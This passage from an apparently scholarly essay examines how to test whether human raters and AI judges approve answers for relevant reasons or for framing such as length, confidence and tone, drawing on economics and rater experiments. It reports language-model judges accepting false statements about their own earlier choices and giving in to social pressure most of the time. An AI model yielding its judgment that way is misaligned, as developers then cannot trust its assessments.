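This all-or-nothing scoring suits the approval test, which a rater fails by getting any version wrong. It also shares a limit that Gardner and colleagues point out in their own method. A failure shows that a model misplaces the boundary between right and wrong answers, but a pass cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

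Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formally defined the invariance half of the test. Let Z be something that should not influence a prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict how helpful readers will find it. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. They say the analyst must judge which influences count as spurious.

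Their definition can be stricter than the approval test. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed, and therefore more helpful review. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must then ignore the extra detail too. The altered versions in the approval test change only the tone, so the detail stays the same.

Ordinary datasets do not contain both X(z) and X(z′), so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a tester can check without having both. Under some assumptions about how the data arose, for example, an invariant predictor must give the same distribution of scores to positive and negative reviews. Meeting this condition does not prove that a predictor is invariant, because changing z could raise some reviews' scores and lower others' while the two distributions stayed the same. Raters with opposite tastes can produce an average effect of zero in the same way.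 *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such a condition to discourage reward models from rewarding features like length, and acknowledges that meeting it does not guarantee invariance.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both halves of the test to train reward models, with some pairs that differ in a relevant attribute and others labelled as ties.

The closest published version of the two-part test examines AI judges, language models that grade other models' outputs. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only formatting, style or word order. Others made a claim more certain or broader, such as by extending it from one river basin to all basins. Three human annotators decided whether each edit made the claim exceed its evidence. The judges kept their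 verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed them after only 31.9% of those that should have.

The judges' task was to detect unsupported certainty, so removing a hedge was one of the edits that should have mattered. They changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. In the painkiller example, by contrast, removing a hedge should not matter.

Chen and colleagues report invariance and sensitivity as two separate rates. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and one that changes it after every edit scores the reverse, so both average 0.5. Taking the lower of the two rates would give both judges 0, so Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. Still, reporting both rates shows which half of the test a judge has failed.

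Two details of their scoring matter when adapting it to human raters. Their sensitivity formula counts any change of verdict, so a judge that rejected a claim but approved an exaggerated version of it would get credit. They also asked for graded scores and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, because moving the cut-off can raise one rate at the expense of the other. A lenient rater who approves anything above 2 out of 10 will look more invariant than a strict rater who would give the same scores, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the rates roughly equal.

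In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) use AI agents to devise such tests for each scoring task and to specify how each edit should change the score. They argue that a fixed list of edits cannot serve every task. Formatting may be irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful to its source but relevant to whether it looks professional. Adding an important detail should raise the coverage score and lower the concision score.

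## Who or what decides which features are relevant?

In the painkiller example, the standard for relevance is the official dosing information, which neither the tester nor the raters can change. Most chatbot answers have no such standard. If a user asks how to deal with a difficult colleague, two good answers may differ in length, warmth and level of detail, and the tester has to decide which of these differences should affect approval.

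If the designers of the test list the relevant features themselves, the test measures agreement with the designers, and a rater who fails it may just have a different idea of a good answer. The designers could avoid imposing their own views by counting a feature as relevant if it reliably changes approval. But then every stable bias would count as a reason. If raters consistently favoured confident prose, confidence would be relevant, and only inconsistent raters could fail the test.

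### What behaviour leaves open

More data about raters' choices would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. The resulting behaviour is the policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

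Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This follows immediately, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the rewards are. A person's behaviour is therefore compatible with any values, provided the person is irrational in the right way. This is true even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

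A rater who always picks the longer of two answers may value length and choose accordingly. He may instead value good content but let length sway him every time, or he may even value brevity and always pick the answer he likes less. All three accounts predict the same choice for every possible pair, so testing him on altered versions of an answer cannot show which account is correct. If a tester pads an answer with repetition and the rater then prefers it, that only confirms that length affects his choices.

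The idea that he wants brevity and always defeats himself seems far-fetched, and scientists often prefer the simpler of several explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of something. If you reverse the sign of every reward in any account of a person and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. A person's true values and their exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

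The simplest accounts include one in which the person values exactly what they do and never errs. On that account, this rater values length. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the account would have to include how much more. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it. Their results also assume that the accounts are written in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen account short. If they are right, preferring simpler accounts tends to mistake biases for values, as does using approval to decide which features are relevant.

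Even a correct model of how a person decides may not settle what they value, as Bernheim illustrates in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). In his example, people pick the option with the highest s among those whose u exceeds some threshold. For a rater, s could be the length of an answer and u its accuracy. The rater may care about accuracy, accept anything accurate enough, and take the longest such answer because it catches his eye. Or he may care about length but notice only answers that are accurate enough to stand out. Or he may care about both and have trouble reconciling them.

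Bernheim also offers a check on contrived explanations. Suppose a man never orders salad, and an economist claims that he prefers it but always follows habit. Bernheim sees no good reason to accept this claim if the man wouldn't choose salad in any setting. Similarly, anyone who thinks the rater values content should be able to name conditions in which the rater would pick a better, shorter answer, such as having ten minutes instead of one. If he picks that answer when given more time, that is some evidence that length had distracted him. But this assumes that unhurried choices express his values better than quick ones, which behaviour alone can't establish.

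People often judge one another to be biased, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about what others probably value and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, do not come from observation alone. A tester also needs such assumptions to decide which features are relevant.

The theorem is less of a threat when the standard of relevance doesn't depend on the rater's values. For example, we can say that 8 grams is the wrong dose without knowing what the rater cares about. The problem is most serious when the standard is supposed to be whatever the rater really values.

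### How economists draw the line

Economists have traditionally judged what is good for people by what they choose, so framing effects gave them a similar problem. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe every choice by a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the choice environment, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default, that may affect behaviour but that a social planner deciding on people's behalf does not treat as relevant.

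Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed a similar model. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue.

Both definitions assume that someone already knows what is relevant. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying their model when the additional information matters. For example, a matchmaker choosing a husband should consider who the bride is.

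Bernheim and Rangel discuss which features of a situation should count as part of the option being chosen. In principle, an analyst could count all of them. An answer shown on the left of the screen at 3 pm would then be a different option from the same answer shown on the right at 4 pm, and a rater who approved one and rejected the other would not be inconsistent. But each option would then exist in only one situation, so a choice made in one situation would give almost no guidance about any other.

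One suggestion is to imagine that someone else makes the choice for you. If a planner is going to give you a red or a green car, the colour is the same whoever chooses, so your preference between the colours is a useful guide for the planner. But "chosen by you at 4 pm" can't be true of a car the planner chooses, so the planner has to treat that condition as ancillary.

In AI training, the developer is the planner and uses raters' choices to decide what kind of answers users get. An answer's position on the rater's screen does not reach the user, so it is ancillary, but length, confidence and warmth do reach the user, just as the dose does. The delegation criterion therefore settles how to classify display order but not most of the features that people disagree about. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify features differently. Their method, which ranks one option above another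 only if no frame reverses the choice, works with any classification.

Frames may also matter in their own right. In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) point out that Salant and Rubinstein treat a deadline as a frame, although people set themselves deadlines to overcome procrastination. They argue that frames, which for them include moods and aspirations, can affect people's welfare as well as their choices. The calm that a warm answer gives a frightened user is arguably an example.

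Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a finer classification. In their theory, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, attends to some of them, and picks the option whose bundle they like best. They distinguish three kinds of property:

- An option property belongs to the option in any context. A yoghurt is low in fat whichever shop sells it.
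- A relational property depends on the option and the context together, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display.
- A context property belongs to the context alone, such as whether the shop is playing music.

For a rater, the dose in an answer is an option property, being longer than the rival answer is a relational property, and time pressure is a context property. Dietrich and List's examples show why it would be wrong to count all option properties as reasons and everything else as framing. A polite dinner guest who never takes the largest piece of cake has a good reason, politeness, but responds to a relational property, because the same piece might be the second largest on another plate. Whether a yoghurt's label has an odd number of letters is an irrelevant option property.

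Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects arise when the context changes which properties people attend to. For example, time pressure might make a rater attend to length instead of accuracy. But we again need a standard of relevance to say which of these the rater should have attended to.

Their theory also needs a list of potentially relevant properties before it can explain anything. They treat this list as an auxiliary hypothesis, a background assumption needed to test a theory. If the list includes properties as specific as "being this yoghurt in this shop", the theory fits any choices and explains none of them. A tester who counts everything that affects raters' approval as relevant has the same problem.

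Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* raises another objection. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theory in which you care only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List of why taste is the property that counts. They could reply that taste is your reason, but that would presuppose reasons instead of explaining them. Serving the coffee in a blue cup would separate taste from colour, much as an altered version separates dose from tone, but it would only show which property influences your choice, not which one should.

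### Possible standards

One possible criterion counts a feature as framing if changing it leaves the information in an answer the same. This works for many simple rewordings. But two answers with the same facts can differ in value, as when one is a clear list of steps and the other is a dense paragraph that the user can't follow. Answers can also differ in information that doesn't matter, as when an answer about a painkiller's dose adds the year the drug was discovered. The criterion therefore has to be limited to relevant information, and the tester must still decide what is relevant. Wording can carry information too. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues note in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that speakers are more likely to call a cup half empty if it was full before, so a listener can learn about its earlier state from the choice of phrase.

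The stated purpose of the task is often a more useful guide to which features are relevant. It explains why removing a hedge mattered in Chen and colleagues' test of AI judges but not in the painkiller example. A more precise purpose makes it easier to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. If raters only have to decide which answer is better overall, it is unclear whether warmth counts. The designers usually set the precise purpose, so the test still measures agreement with them. But a rater who agrees to check doses and then rewards tone has failed by a standard they accepted.

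Stability across raters and settings seems a more neutral test because it requires no list of relevant features, but it could protect the most harmful framing effects, the ones that nearly all raters share. Bernheim and Rangel consider two such criteria, coherence and preponderance. An analyst who looks for coherence keeps the choices that fit together and ignores isolated anomalies. But all behaviour is coherent within a narrow enough scope, and a taste for confident prose can be coherent too. An analyst who looks for preponderance follows what a person usually does, but the usual setting may not be the one in which people understand their options best. If 95 raters skim an answer and five look up the dose it gives, the five are the better guide.

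Later outcomes are a better standard when someone can verify them, as with a program that either runs or crashes. But someone still has to choose which outcome to measure. An answer to a medical question might reassure the user but delay a visit to the doctor. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so bad advice sometimes turns out well. Many outputs, such as a poem or a letter of condolence, have no obvious outcome to verify.

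A tester who measures regret by asking people later whether they still approve may not avoid the choice of outcome. Bernheim objects that this arbitrarily favours the later point of view over the earlier one. A user may regret following sound advice only because of bad luck.

Bernheim would rather look for errors in how people understood their options. He and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain, who sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They count a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and chooses differently once they understand them. To apply this to approval, a tester could ask raters what dose an answer recommended. If a rater who approved an answer recommending 8 grams thought it recommended 4, the approval is suspect whether or not tone counts as a relevant feature.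 But a rater who understood both answers and still preferred the confident one has made no mistake of this kind.

Another option is to let raters decide which differences matter. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Kahneman and Tversky eventually took this approach to framing experiments, letting decision makers consider both versions and then judge whether the differences justified different choices. But people who show a framing effect do not always consider it a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments from 1993 in which 69% and 47% of the participants who had shown a framing effect said they should have treated the two versions the same.

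People's judgments about their own values can also depend on framing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments shift with the order of questions. Asking people which of their judgments to trust produces another judgment that may need checking, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical stopping point. Raters may also sincerely endorse a preference that does not serve users.

A tester could instead start with a provisional list and revise it against cases. The list might class warmth as framing until the tester considers the person panicking about a presentation and decides that warmth is relevant when a user is distressed. This resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann regard such methods as underdefined, and careful people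 could end up with different lists.

Revising the list also makes it possible to excuse any failure. Dietrich and List recall that when Mercury's orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the difference. A tester who reclassifies a feature as relevant whenever raters respond to it explains away the raters' failures in much the same way. The best safeguard is to fix the list before collecting approval data and to revise it only for reasons that don't depend on the raters' results.

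Even a good list of relevant features may not show which answer is better, because it doesn't specify how much each feature counts. To adapt an example from McKenzie and colleagues, suppose accuracy counts between two and three times as much as clarity, and the standard is no more precise than this. An answer that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. But if the second answer scores 7.5 for clarity, the first is better when accuracy counts three times as much (20 against 19.5) and worse when it counts twice as much (15 against 15.5). McKenzie and colleagues argue that in such cases people may choose differently under different frames without making an error. Altered versions largely avoid this problem because they change only one feature at a time.

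### When the circle is harmless

The table applies five of these standards to four features of an answer about painkillers. It has no row for a provisional list, because such a list could draw on any of the five.

| Standard | Position on the rater's screen | Wrong dose | Empty hedges | Warmth towards a distressed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same information | Framing | Reason | Framing | Framing, if the advice is the same |
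| Stated purpose: choose the more helpful answer | Framing | Reason | Probably framing | Probably a reason |
| Stability across raters and settings | A reason if raters reliably favour one side | A reason if raters reliably notice | A reason if raters reliably dislike hedges | A reason if raters reliably like warmth |
| Verified outcome: the user takes a safe dose | Framing | Reason | Depends on whether hedges affect what users do | Depends on whether warmth affects what users do |
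| Rater endorsement | Almost certainly framing | Reason | Raters may disagree | Raters may disagree |

Stability is a poor standard on its own because any widespread bias would meet it. The other standards give the same result for screen position and the dose, but different results for warmth.

Display order is the clearest case of a framing feature. If the tester assigns positions at random, an answer's position carries no information about its quality, and users never see it. A rater who picks whichever answer is on the left, even when it is clearly worse, fails the invariance half of the test under any sensible standard. If the answers are equally good and the rater must choose, picking the left one is a harmless way to break the tie, so a fair test should allow ties or use answers of clearly different quality. The time of day and the answer the rater judged just before are similar to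 display order. The order of points within an answer is different because users see it too.

The features that most clearly count as reasons are those that someone can check independently, such as a dose, a sum or whether a program runs. For these features and for display order, the circularity of using human judgment to test human judgment is harmless because the standard doesn't come from the approval being tested.

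For length, confidence and warmth, the standard usually rests on judgments that people can reasonably dispute. The test can still be useful if the tester states those judgments, because the measurements don't depend on them. In the earlier example with four groups of raters, confidence raised approval by 0.30 on average, whether or not we call confidence framing. Someone who thinks confidence is a good reason can accept the figure and reject only the label. Bernheim and Rangel claim a similar advantage for their framework, which lets analysts find the source of their disagreement when they reach different conclusions because they classified features differently.

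A tester can report the results under several standards for what counts as a reason. If raters fail under all of them, the dispute over standards makes little practical difference. If they pass only when confidence counts as a reason, people who disagree about the raters' approval need to argue about whether confidence should count.

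## Can raters say which features should sway them?

A tester can ask raters which features should sway them instead of imposing a list. If a rater says that confidence should not count but then gives confident answers higher marks, the rater has failed to meet their own standard.

### A protocol for raters

The procedure would have four steps.

1. Before raters see any outputs, the tester asks which features ought to affect their approval. For example, if two answers give the same medical advice, should the one that sounds surer get a higher mark? The order matters, because a rater who has just approved a long answer may feel a need to defend length.
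2. The tester uses altered versions to measure which features actually move each rater.
3. The tester shows raters their mismatches. A rater who said that tone should not count might see that they gave the confident 4-gram answer a 9 and the hedged one a 7.
4. The rater can change the marks, change the list, change both or leave everything as it is.

A rater who changes the marks is treating the original judgment as a mistake, while one who changes the list has decided that tone is a reason after all. If a rater changes neither, the result is harder to interpret. Economists have run similar protocols using choices between gambles.

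### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, about six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Participants judged each rule in the abstract, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. They had a reason to answer carefully, because a rule they endorsed could later be used to make a choice for them that determined their pay. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would accept anything that looked like a rule.

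About 85% of participants endorsed each rule, and about 10% endorsed its opposite. They then chose between gambles that had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments. Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants broke rules they had endorsed 30% of the time and rules they had not endorsed 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

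Finally, participants saw each endorsed rule beside the choices that broke it. In 47% of these conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule. They left 37% unresolved and made some other change in 3%. When the rule was one of the opposites, they dropped it more often (35%) than they changed their choices to fit it (20%), so they were not simply obeying whatever rule they saw.

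This result is weaker when each rule is examined separately. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that participants clearly favoured only two of the six rules over their opposites: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the experiment online for the second rule, with 451 people. Participants who had endorsed and broken the rule revised 21% of their violations to follow it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. By the same measure, the original figures were 71% and 17%.

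Bayle and colleagues suspect that people often fail to recognise violations of complicated rules, even when someone points them out. If so, the protocol should work best with simple standards such as "ignore which side of the screen an answer is on". A rater may agree that an answer should sound only as sure as the evidence allows, but still not see how a particular mark breaks that rule.

### Reconciling answers given under different frames

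In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) came closer to running the invariance half of the test. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same options in seven frames. For instance, one frame showed a gamble as two stages, each with a 50% chance, and another showed the same gamble as a single stage with 25% chances.

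On later screens, students saw two of their choices together and were asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. They could then change either choice, both or neither. About half of these screens showed choices that already agreed, to check whether the invitation to reconsider was enough to make students change their minds.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, students revised 46% of the conflicting pairs to be consistent but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Their choices contained 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% at the end of the second session.

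One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe one. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, and Benjamin and colleagues think these choices may reflect what some people really want. A useful protocol for raters should also be able to find that an influence persists, since it has to separate influences people disown from those they stand by.

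The students' explanations are harder to interpret. When asked why they had revised a choice, students said in 46% of answers that they had made a mistake, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the revised choice, because they think deliberation helps people understand their preferences. But the second answer could mean that the procedure gave students a new preference. A rater's revised marks would then reflect careful thought, but they would not show what the original approval had expressed.

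### How well do people know what sways them?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case for doubting that people can say what sways them. In its stockings experiment, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

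Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices with general theories about what is likely to influence someone. These explanations are accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. By this account, raters who marked an answer down for a wrong dose would probably say so, but raters swayed by its position on the screen would not. The interpretation of the experiment remains disputed, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings rest on a mistaken view of what introspection should be expected to reveal.

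Newer evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices and were paid for accuracy.

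However, Morris and colleagues gave participants the attributes, whereas a rater who reads a chatbot's answer sees no label such as "confidence: high". Raters may therefore know fairly well how they weighed the features they were attending to, but the invariance half of the test most needs to detect the influences they did not notice.

### Swapping a rater's choice

Wu's own experiment tested raters' self-knowledge using choice blindness, a technique in which an experimenter secretly replaces what a person chose and watches whether the person notices. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

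Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. After the swap, the page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu used language models, with manual checks, to sort the justifications by the answer they matched:

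| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of the justifications, people were clearly defending an answer they had rejected. Reasons that fitted the real choice were more common, which suggests that many participants partly remembered why they had made it.

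The design also made swaps hard to notice. The justification page showed only one answer, with no letter to identify it. To object, participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked and be sure enough to contradict the software. Someone can reject an answer for a good reason, such as a wrong date, and soon forget which answer contained it. Many of the preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

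Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured pupil dilation to look for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Wu accepts that people may have noticed some of the swaps counted as missed. In Wu's experiment, nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards.

Wu argues that a rater who notices the swap but stays silent leaves the same corrupted label as one who notices nothing, so the distinction makes no difference to AI training. But ordinary rating software records what the rater clicked and doesn't swap it, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The experiment also doesn't measure sensitivity or invariance, because Wu changed the answer after the rater had judged it.

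The result does show that a fluent justification is weak evidence of what caused a choice. Testers therefore have to measure what sways raters, as in the protocol's second step. The third step should also show raters both versions in full, with the marks they actually gave, because people may accept a false record of their own judgment.

### Knowing what ought to count

Poor self-knowledge is less of a problem for the rest of the protocol, because raters can say which features should sway them without knowing which ones did. The people in the stockings experiment could presumably have said that position was no reason to prefer one pair, although none of them realised that it had influenced them. In the protocol, raters say which features should count, and the tester runs experiments to find out which ones affect their approval.

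The reply has limits. Raters cannot rule out a feature they have never thought of, so the tester has to suggest candidates, and the designers' views again influence which questions are asked. A rater who sees a mismatch may also invent a justification for it, such as that the confident answer was more detailed. The tester can rebut that claim only if the two versions differ only in tone.

### Language-model judges and reversed labels

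Replacing human raters with language models would not remove these problems. Wu tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. A follow-up message then calmly stated that the model had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could check the statement by rereading their first reply, which was still in the conversation. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still made almost no errors.

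Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable data, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. If a tester ran the protocol on such a model, slightly leading wording in the fourth step could decide whether it changed its marks or its list.

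Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained models of two sizes on about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversing between 0% and 50% of the choices. The usual check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

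The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which gives a score gap of about 2.2 points. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap falls to about 1.05. A still has the higher score, so pairwise accuracy does not reflect the smaller gap.

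With limited data, some rankings change too. With 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs. Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones, as expected, because such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

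In Wu's experiment, the reward scores also followed the length of the answers more closely as the labels got worse. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the scores bunched together near zero, but their rank correlation with length was still 0.39. Reversing half the labels makes them random, so they should not teach a model to favour long answers. Some of a reward model's bias towards long answers may therefore come from how it learns, in which case better raters would not remove that part.

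### Framed endorsements, regress and disagreement

People's views about what should count may themselves depend on how the question is asked. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the implausible opposites in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had made the ordinary rules look better. They left out the opposites and called the rules "choice assistants". They also displayed the gambles so that participants could see what they might miss by choosing each one. The wish to avoid regret then gave participants a reason to break a rule.

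Endorsement of the four rules they tested ranged from 40% to 83%. The least popular rule says that if two gambles share an outcome, replacing it with another shared outcome should not change which gamble you prefer. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% endorsed this rule. The two groups also read different explanations of the rules, so the gap has no single clear cause. In Bayle and colleagues' online experiment, 78% endorsed the independence of irrelevant alternatives and 51% endorsed its opposite, so at least 29% endorsed both.

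A tester should ask raters in several ways which features should affect their marks. If a rater agrees that an answer deserves a higher mark for sounding sure, and later agrees that the same answer deserves a higher mark for sounding unsure, neither reply is much use as a standard for judging the rater's marks.

When two wordings give different lists, asking the rater which one to trust leads to the regress that Bernheim and Rangel noted, though repeated questioning may end it in practice. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, the median number of inconsistencies fell from six to two in the first session and was one by the end of the second. If students had only been making their answers consistent, they might have settled on different ones in each session. Their choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% after it, so they moved slightly towards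 the same preferences.

People may also stop revising because they are tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where participants paid $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A list that stays the same on different days is better evidence of a settled view than one that stops changing late in a long session.

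Even settled views differ between people. Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify about half of their participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% deliberately broke at least one. Raters may be just as divided about whether warmth or confidence should sway them.

Judging each rater by their own list allows for these differences, but it can pass one rater and fail another who gave identical marks. For example, if two raters both give the confident 4-gram answer a 9 and the hedged one a 7, the rater who thinks confidence should count passes and the rater who thinks it shouldn't count fails, even though a reward model learns the same preference from both. Judging everyone by the majority's list avoids this, but a rater can then fail just for disagreeing with the majority.

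When raters disagree about whether a feature such as confidence should sway them, the tester can compare the marks given by the two groups. If both reward confidence equally, their disagreement has little influence on their marks, much as endorsing a rule had little influence on whether people followed it in the economists' experiments. If only the raters who endorse confidence reward it, the training data reflects a difference of opinion, and the developer has to decide whose view the chatbot should learn.

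## When are length, confidence, clarity and politeness reasons to approve?

Confidence can be a reason to approve some answers but not others. A pharmacist's confident tone is useful information if she has just checked the dose, but a chatbot's is useless if it sounds sure about everything. Length, clarity and politeness vary in the same way, so it makes little sense to class any of these features as always a reason or always framing. A tester can instead ask what a feature conveys in a particular kind of answer, and whether raters still respond to changes in the feature when the information it conveys stays the same.

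### What a feature conveys and what is left over

Suppose a user asks how to unblock a sink, and 50% of raters approve a short answer. A longer answer that adds three useful steps gets 72%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It would be wrong to credit length with the whole 22 points, because the longer answer also contains more advice. The tester therefore writes a third answer, which is as long as the second but spends the extra words repeating the advice in the first. If 58% approve it, length has a leftover effect of 8 points, which remains even though the advice is the same. The other 14 points are a conveyed effect, which comes from the added steps. With Y as the approval rate:

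- Total effect: Y(long, more advice) − Y(short, less advice) = 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22
- Leftover effect: Y(long, less advice) − Y(short, less advice) = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08
- Conveyed effect: Y(long, more advice) − Y(long, less advice) = 0.72 − 0.58 = 0.14

The tester could also make the split by fitting the three extra steps into an answer as short as the first. If 68% approve that one, the conveyed effect is 18 points and the leftover effect only 4. The two results differ because length and advice interact, as tone and dose did in the earlier table. Here, raters give more credit for padding when an answer has little else to offer. A tester who can test both versions should report both results.

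A feature such as length can affect approval through what it conveys. This effect is a response to reasons only if what the feature conveys is true and relevant. For example, if a longer answer about a plumbing repair adds three steps that would crack the pipe, those steps should lower approval. Any effect that remains after accounting for what the feature conveys is framing, if approval should depend only on the advice.

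A confident tone suggests that an answer is probably right. To see whether raters also like the tone for other reasons, the tester can tell them that an expert has confirmed the dose in both versions and check whether they still prefer the confident one. But the tone is a good reason to trust an answer only if the chatbot's confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones, so the tester has to check the chatbot's accuracy too.

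### Length

Extra words are a reason to approve an answer when they add a missing step, a warning or a helpful example, but not when they repeat the answer or add generalities.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people think an answer is more accurate when its explanation is longer. Language models answered multiple-choice and trivia questions and explained each answer in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest version, about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. Each of the 179 participants saw one version of the answer to each of 40 questions and estimated the chance that it was right.

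Longer explanations raised these estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest version, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the long and briefest versions could easily be chance.

The long explanations contained reasons, and an expert might have spotted a bad one, but most participants knew too little to do so. On the multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 had answered, they got 51% right with its help, while the model alone got 52%. Whether an explanation is a reason to approve or only framing can therefore depend on whether the rater is able to check it.

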